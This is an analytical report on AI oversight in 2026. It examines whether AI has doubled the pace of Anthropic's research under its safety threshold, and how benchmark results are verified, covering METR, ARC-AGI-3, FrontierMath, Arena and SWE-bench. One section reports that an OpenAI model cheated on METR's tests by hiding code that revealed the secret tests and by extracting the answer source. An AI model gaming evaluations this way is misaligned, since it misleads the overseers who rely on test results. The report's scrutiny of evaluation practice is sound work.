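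The precautionary wording worked as intended here, because the controls came more than three weeks before the firm ruling. That ruling then barely delayed the release. The release isn't necessarily a breach of the framework, which permits releasing a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI itself again decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

"Cannot rule out" also doesn't specify a probability. One committee might consider a danger ruled out at 1% and another at 20%. The developer decides how hard to test, and it can rule out a danger too easily by testing half-heartedly, since a weak attempt to make a model do something harmful will usually fail.

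### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

The most disputed threshold of 2026 concerns research at Anthropic. If AI helps a company do its research, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. People call the extreme form of this cycle "recursive self-improvement." Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

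Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at dramatic acceleration of its research, which it defines as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" (quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the August Risk Report). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this as two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

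METR's reviewers had already raised the question of speed in May 2026, when they found Anthropic's case on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequately supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

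In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had access to both the public report and a private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agree that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but think it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Scripps News reports that they also judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

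Anthropic ruled again in September, in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5. It found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in that card was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

On 2 November Anthropic gave investors a more cautious view in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. A prospectus has to describe the risks to a company's business. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the filing, reports two new warnings in it. The first is that Anthropic might soon meet its policy's definition, based on its expectations for future models rather than on its current ones. The second is that it had previously failed to notice significant acceleration until after it had happened.

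METR published its own findings three days later, after working with Anthropic's data for eleven weeks. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on interviews and internal records, and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain.

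Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, compared her colleagues' report with the policy and wrote, "It looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." This goes further than METR's review, which says only that an earlier crossing was plausible. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the report on the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

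### Why the same numbers support both answers

Cotra and Anthropic needn't disagree about any measurement. Taken alone, the phrase "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" compares an earlier pace with the present one, whatever caused the difference. Anthropic's statements in August and September concern only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. On that reading, a company that doubled its pace by hiring brilliant people wouldn't have crossed the threshold.

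The table applies METR's guess of 80% to its benchmark estimate.

| Comparison | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace now against pace before October 2025 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| The same, counting only the 80% of the gain due to AI | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Pace now against what it would be today without AI | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In the second row, 80% of the 0.9 gain over the old pace is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. The third row compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace if it lost its AI tools now. It would keep the other 20% of the gain and go at about 1.18 times the old pace, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. This row is probably the closest to how Anthropic described the question in August.

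Every best estimate in the table is below 2 and every high end is above it. The likeliest answer on each of the three readings is therefore that the threshold hasn't been crossed, but someone who needs to rule out a crossing can't do so on any of them. If METR's interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the overall pace has doubled, and perhaps a 20% chance that AI's share of the gain is a doubling by itself. Neither figure allows for error in the 80%, which is a guess from evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

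The answer depends largely on the burden of proof. If safeguards should be in place whenever the threshold *may* have been crossed, a 20% chance seems like enough to require them. If they should wait for a finding that it has been crossed, Anthropic can reasonably say they aren't required yet. The companies accepted the first standard for weapons and hacking, and it isn't obvious why research speed should be treated differently, especially as Anthropic has told investors that it noticed earlier accelerations late. One defence of waiting for a finding is that the threshold of 2 was presumably set below the really dangerous level, so it includes a margin for error. METR's review partly fits that defence, because it calls the threshold an early warning and found the risk low even though the models may have crossed it.

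The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. If it was speeding up their work by 10% then, the measured 1.9 becomes about 2.1 times the pace without any AI, and the best estimate of the overall acceleration crosses the threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gives a reason to adjust the estimate downward. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

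### How long is sustained?

Anthropic's September finding was about a sustained acceleration, and "sustained" needs a defined length of time. Requiring the acceleration to last is sensible, because a company can have one very good quarter, and a safety policy shouldn't switch on and off with each new model.

METR's figure of 1.9 covers roughly a year, which most people would call sustained, but the 80% figure covers only the end of that year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time. Rodriguez lists some possible causes, such as a hiring spree, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough, which may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. If AI accounted for an average of 50% of the acceleration over the whole year, it would have raised the average pace to only about 1.45 times the old one. So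 Anthropic could accept METR's figures and still say that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling.

But waiting for a sustained doubling would delay the safeguards. If the rule required six months at twice the old pace, the company could confirm a crossing only after making what would have been a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and by then it would have newer models. Measuring the trend from benchmark scores causes a similar delay, since it takes several models to show that scores are rising faster. Forecasts would give more warning, and Anthropic's remark to investors about future models suggests that it makes them, but they leave even more room for judgement to an arbiter with a stake in the result.

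### Which tests, and which models

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks in which the AI works as an agent, while mathematics largely determines the top scores on Epoch's. He prefers Anthropic's version for this purpose because coding agents are what would start the feedback loop.

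That is a fair argument for the index, but the company being judged chose it. The index mostly measures tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and METR warns that progress on messier work may be slower. Anyone who calls progress "twice as fast" is also assuming that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. If recent points are easier to gain, the pace could seem to double without any important change.

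A steeper line doesn't show what caused it either. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented that method without much help from AI. METR's case for the 80% therefore has to rest on other evidence, little of which is public.

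The estimate also depends on whether Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The company had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times by adding newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

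The threshold should surely cover unreleased models, because Anthropic's researchers use those to build the next ones. If a policy counted only released models, a company could postpone a crossing by postponing a launch. Still, it is a little uncomfortable that three models at the end of the line could move the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and that outsiders can't test any of them.

### What staff say about their own speed

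The most dramatic figures come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. In October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

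A tool can speed up a researcher's own work far more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent on the researcher's own work and five spent waiting for experiments to run. A tool that makes the researcher 12 times faster cuts the first five weeks to about three days, but the experiments still take five weeks, so the project finishes about 1.8 times faster. With this invented division of time, the employees could be right about their own speedup and the company could still fall short of a doubling.

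METR's staff disagree about how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that if each line was worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that colleagues reject his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, he has shown only that individual researchers' output more than doubled, while the policy's threshold concerns the progress of the research as a whole.

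According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR got a high estimate because it was looking for one, but doesn't show that the estimate is right.

### What Anthropic removed

METR saw much more than it could publish. It had internal benchmark scores, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, forecasts for a future model, and about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it.

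McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because they might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a tradeoff, and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

The second reason is serious. If AI-driven research is dangerous because it goes too fast, publishing a description of how to do it well would work against safety. The reason is also stronger because it would apply whether METR's findings made Anthropic look good or bad. But the dispute is over what caused the acceleration, and the reason is broad enough to cover the material about causes, which is exactly what Anthropic removed. According to Scripps News, the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates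 of the acceleration. A more precise estimate of AI's share of the acceleration would presumably help a rival much less than a description of the methods behind it, unless METR had broken the estimate down by research area, which would show the rival where to invest.

METR supplies a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. Rodriguez reports that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

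A reader who accepts the 80% figure is therefore relying on both METR's honesty and its interpretation of ambiguous data. METR's honesty is easier to accept, since it reported that Anthropic's public account had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic let it do so. Interpretation normally improves when other experts can challenge it, but here they can't. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth accepting them, endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full version without releasing it to Anthropic's rivals.

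### A ruling with shares on sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report. The company and its employees therefore had a large financial interest in how people saw its research while it was deciding what to say about the threshold. It isn't clear which answer would have benefited them financially, since the same finding can attract investors and bring new duties. A company can also face legal claims if its prospectus misleads buyers, so it may have more reason to be candid there than in a Risk Report. None of this shows that the offering changed any ruling or redaction.

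A smaller question is who inside the company decides. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* calls McCandlish the company's responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees the policy, while an almost identical Scripps News story calls him chief architect. If NDTV is right, the person who publicly defended the redactions also has a leading part in the decision that those redactions make hard to check.

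Anthropic had apparently issued no new ruling on the threshold by the end of November. On 30 November, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

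One might expect these steps from a company that thinks it is close to the threshold or can't rule out having crossed it. Tech Trenches is scornful of them. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. Anthropic also decides when the security work is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk.

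## Who verifies a benchmark result?

The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before came from benchmark scores, and every benchmark score depends on human judgment. The developer or the maker of the test usually chooses the problems, writes the answer key, sets up the software around the model and decides how to handle odd results, and both have a stake in the score.

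### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

METR measures a model's skill at software work by its time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the horizon from how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model runs for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

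In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. A harness is the software that provides a model's tools, memory handling and prompts during a test. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

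The horizon depends on how METR marks those attempts:

| Marked as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule is to mark attempts that involve cheating as failures, since the horizon is meant to measure whether a model can do the work. This could understate Sol's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. It could also overstate it, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Marking the attempts as successes measures how well the model can get a passing score. That may matter to somebody worried about hacking, but it is a poor guide to engineering ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.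 The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations.

METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still had to say whether the model was dangerous, and it concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. Because its own measurement had failed, METR had to base that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

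OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone at their request, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result was about the choice of harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation makes the test and runs it on leading models.

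OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began dropping the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

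François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out a harness built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports them and their cost. A harness built for the benchmark can produce a high score on one game that does not carry over to others. With a harness tuned to particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, according to the software company Noqta.

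When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Changing the harness affected the score more than changing the reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

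OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses 99.9% because, according to a footnote, the two settings are closer to real use and don't specifically target this test. ARC Prize prefers 62.7% for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Both reasons are good, because the two harnesses' scores are useful for different purposes. A customer deciding whether to use Astra for long tasks should care about the adapter score, since they can switch those settings on. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs both models to have been tested under the same conditions, or at least equally good ones. Even the standard harness may not have provided that. The Decoder describes an unresolved complaint that ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features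 Anthropic's already had.

OpenAI's comparison is much harder to defend than its choice of harness. The table in its announcement puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's figure comes from the standard harness and Astra's does not, and OpenAI had spent part of July explaining why Sol's figure was too low. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

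### Scores that moved after the launch

OpenAI also changed some of the numbers in its announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's score on one hacking test doubled, and OpenAI said it might reverse the change because the higher figure came from a setting customers couldn't buy.

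An embargoed draft had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at the maximum reasoning effort. The 99.9% result came from a lower setting. The announcement discloses that its scores are the best at any effort. But with only one run at each of six settings, the best score will tend to be slightly higher than the average Astra would get from repeated runs at that setting.

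Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini about "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. OpenAI said the changes were fixes meant to make the numbers its best estimate, and some of them did favour Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI wasn't surprised that scores shifted around the time of a launch, when the final model and its settings are often still changing. He wants companies that revise a score to state what they changed about the test. This would take an honest company very little effort, and it would have settled most of the argument about Astra.

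### The answer key OpenAI owned

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, raises a different worry because the developer that reported a record score also owned the questions. Early models had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25%. On the same day, Epoch AI released a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

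Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned what that support involved a month later, from a LessWrong forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems even by email, to keep the answers from leaking. Many hadn't known that an AI developer was paying for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was involved, and Epoch AI conceded that it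 should have done this more systematically.

An Epoch AI employee apologised on LessWrong and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. He also described the holdout set as a safeguard that let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician had written that his team was still developing the holdout set. The mathematician personally believed the o3 score, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

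A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark's problems can still gain an advantage from having them. If it can test itself on the benchmark every day, it can compare many versions of a model and keep the ones that score well. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it.

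Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI had used an earlier set of problems and might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. The released o3 also wasn't the model OpenAI had demonstrated in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but anyone who expected to buy the model that scored 25% would have been disappointed.

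The holdout set can reveal only fairly large differences. On its 50 problems, a model with a true success rate of 25% would usually score between 13% and 37%. If a developer's model had memorised the answers to the other 250 problems, it would probably score clearly lower on the holdout set, but an advantage of five percentage points from repeated testing would be too small to distinguish from chance.

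The answer key was a bigger problem. Epoch AI had arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350, or 42%, had errors. Scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

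Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing a correction that makes its earlier reviews look poor. But the errors lasted over a year partly because the problems were private, so outsiders couldn't check the answer key. OpenAI could see most of it, and any developer in that position can learn which wrong answers count as correct.

### Twenty-seven tries at the leaderboard

Arena, the leaderboard used to settle some of the prediction markets described earlier, ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which model wrote it. The site, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns the votes into ratings much as chess rating systems do with game results.

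*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Its main complaint was that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they wanted. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Meta released Llama 4.

This can raise a score even when all the versions are equally good. A rating is the model's true rating plus some luck in the voting. If the luck has a standard deviation of σ points, the best of n equal versions will on average score

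true rating + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. With σ at 10 points, a company that tried 27 identical models and reported the best would gain about 20 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model, and the copies came out 17 points apart.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that the largest companies received far more of Arena's data than others did. It estimated that Google got 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights got 29.7% combined. In one experiment, training a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

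Arena replied that any provider could submit models for private testing, and that one who submitted fewer than its rivals hadn't been treated unfairly. It also said the paper had undercounted open models. It disputed the simulations, arguing that in reality the versions differ and a company that releases the best one has simply chosen well. That argument is partly right. The luck in a score should also fade as the released model collects new votes, provided the votes from the private trial don't count.

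That defence fails if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, but the model on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena said Meta had misread its policy, and Arena tightened its rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, though its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said the results had been "fudged", as Forlini recounts.

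Both sides of this dispute had a stake in it. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard. Arena, which began as a university project, raised $100 million in 2025 from investors led by the University of California's investment arm and Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in OpenAI. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By then it was selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, at a rate of about $30 million a year. That business gives Arena reason both to protect its reputation for accuracy and to avoid annoying its largest customers.

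### Can a competitor audit the test?

OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it also used to advertise its own models. The original SWE-bench, which academics created in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. A model passes a problem if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the problems, and with the original team it published the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year, almost every AI developer, including OpenAI, used it to advertise its models.

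In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its own coding benchmark and told people to stop using it. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4%) rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, since the answers had been public for years. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but later audited that too and withdrew its support.

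OpenAI had something to gain from the first audit, because Anthropic's models narrowly led on Verified at the time and OpenAI had just claimed the best score on Pro. But the audit criticised a test that OpenAI itself had endorsed, and the second audit meant abandoning OpenAI's own recommendation. OpenAI is less likely to have invented findings that were awkward for it.

The problems, tests and repairs in Verified are public, so readers can check an audit without settling the question of motive. If an auditor names a problem and shows a correct repair that the tests reject, anyone can run the tests and see. A rival's audit is then about as trustworthy as anybody's. For this to work, the auditor has to publish every disputed problem, the reason for each verdict and the reviewers' disagreements, not only a few vivid examples. Claims about what models have memorised are harder to check, particularly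 if they depend on a developer's private access to its own model.

Publishing the list wouldn't correct for the way OpenAI chose the problems. It audited those that models often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests so lenient that they accept broken repairs, because models pass those. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to the other 362 problems. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had faulty tests. A fairer audit would include a random sample of the problems that models pass, and hide from the reviewers which company's model had passed them.

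### Medals and marking schemes

Mathematical proofs are harder to mark than software because a proof can be nearly right. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each said its model had scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. The contest's own coordinators marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on its score.

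The cutoff for a gold medal was also 35, so a single lost point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking guidelines, which outsiders don't have. His objection was reasonable, even though he worked for OpenAI's rival, because former medallists can tell whether a proof is correct but can't know whether the official markers would have deducted a point for a skipped step. OpenAI did publish the proofs, and nobody seems to have found a serious error.

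Even with official marking, the organisers could confirm only that the proofs were correct. They said they couldn't validate how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

Some companies offer less than either of these. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI graded its own model's answers to the 2025 American math olympiad without much transparency, a common practice that makes comparison difficult.

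First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, showed in February 2026 that a company's chosen judges can miss errors. A group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work and posted the answers in encrypted form, so that nobody could copy the answers and the group couldn't change them. OpenAI tried all ten questions, consulted experts, and announced that at least six of its proofs were probably correct. After the group released its commentary and other mathematicians had read the proofs, OpenAI conceded that one of the six was wrong. Its experts were presumably honest, but they were fewer and had less time than the people who read the proofs afterwards.

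### A judge that checks every step

A proof checker removes most of this judgement. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a small core program can check each step. If one step doesn't follow, the whole proof fails. Anyone who runs the check gets the same result, whatever their stake in it. In 2025 the company Harmonic supported its claim of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs for five of the six problems.

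Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Small conventions can change the meaning. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A mathematician who forgot this could write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove, or false. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the statement's assumptions contradict each other.

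In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people announced that AI had solved an open problem. The proof was valid, but the formal version lacked a condition that Erdős had left out of some of his papers. Without that condition, the problem follows fairly easily from a known result. The version with the condition was still open.

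The arbiter still has much less to check than before, perhaps a page of definitions in the formal statement instead of a hundred pages of argument in a proof checked by hand. The arbiter should also look at the list of assumptions that Lean can print for any theorem, in case someone has slipped in an extra one. It helps if somebody other than the company writes the formal statement before the attempt begins. This method can't settle most benchmark disputes. There is no formal definition of a better chatbot answer, for example, and testers increasingly have language models grade such answers, even though those models have biases.

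### What private tests, reruns and fixed rules prevent

Private test sets stop a model from scoring well just because it has already seen the answers. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives an example from an earlier version of its test. One program from 2020 scored 39% on the public puzzles but only 17% on the semi-private ones, while another entry scored 42% and 43%. The first had apparently been fitted to the public puzzles, and the two would have looked almost equal on a public test alone.

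Running a private test on a company's model means sending that company the questions. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak, so it calls the set semi-private and replaces the test about once a year. Privacy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, as FrontierMath's answer key showed. SWE-bench was public, so anyone could check its tests, but models had learned the answers. A benchmark's maker can get some of the benefits of both privacy and openness by letting a few outside experts with no tie to a developer inspect the private questions, and by publishing each set when it retires it.

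An independent rerun can reveal whether a developer tested a different model from the one it sells, or reported only its luckiest attempt. It wouldn't have found the errors in FrontierMath, because a second tester using the same faulty answer key would have made the same scoring mistakes. Reruns can also be expensive. At list prices, the twelve results that ARC Prize published for Astra, six in each harness, cost about $360,000. At those prices, a small non-profit will find free credits from developers very tempting, and ARC Prize accepts both credits and donations from them.

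ARC Prize has better safeguards against conflicts of interest than most test makers. It names its donors, bars people with an interest in a company from decisions about it, and has an academic panel review its methods, though not each result. It also has a policy that sponsors get no special influence over its benchmarks. But in a March 2026 appeal to donors, it offered some of them places in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future tests. That offer is hard to reconcile with the policy, even if no donor has ever changed a puzzle.

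Fixed harness rules prevent a tester or developer from trying several arrangements and choosing one after seeing the scores. The rules have to cover the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, the memory settings and the treatment of cheating. METR's three figures for Sol did less harm than they might have because readers could see which one METR's existing standard rule produced. The tester also has to follow the rules. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but the lowest cost ARC Prize lists for Astra is $17,332.

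No harness stays fair forever, because developers change how their models manage memory, and a rule written for last year's models may severely limit this year's. ARC Prize will now report results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. A tester that adds a new harness should also use it to rerun the older models that people will use for comparison. Otherwise, the next table will again compare a new model under its best conditions with an old model under its worst.

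## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

Readers can judge a public benchmark by looking at its questions. They can't do that with an evaluator who works inside a developer's offices and sees confidential material, so they have to judge the evaluator's position instead. "Independent" is too vague a word for this, because an evaluator can be free of a developer in one respect and depend on it in another. It helps to ask about each respect separately:

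- who chooses the evaluator
- who pays
- who sets the scope of the work
- what the evaluator can see
- who controls publication
- whether the developer's staff may speak freely
- what other business the evaluator does with the developer

The autumn 2026 arrangements vary a lot on these points. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies have since named their evaluators.

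### A consulting firm with a Claude business

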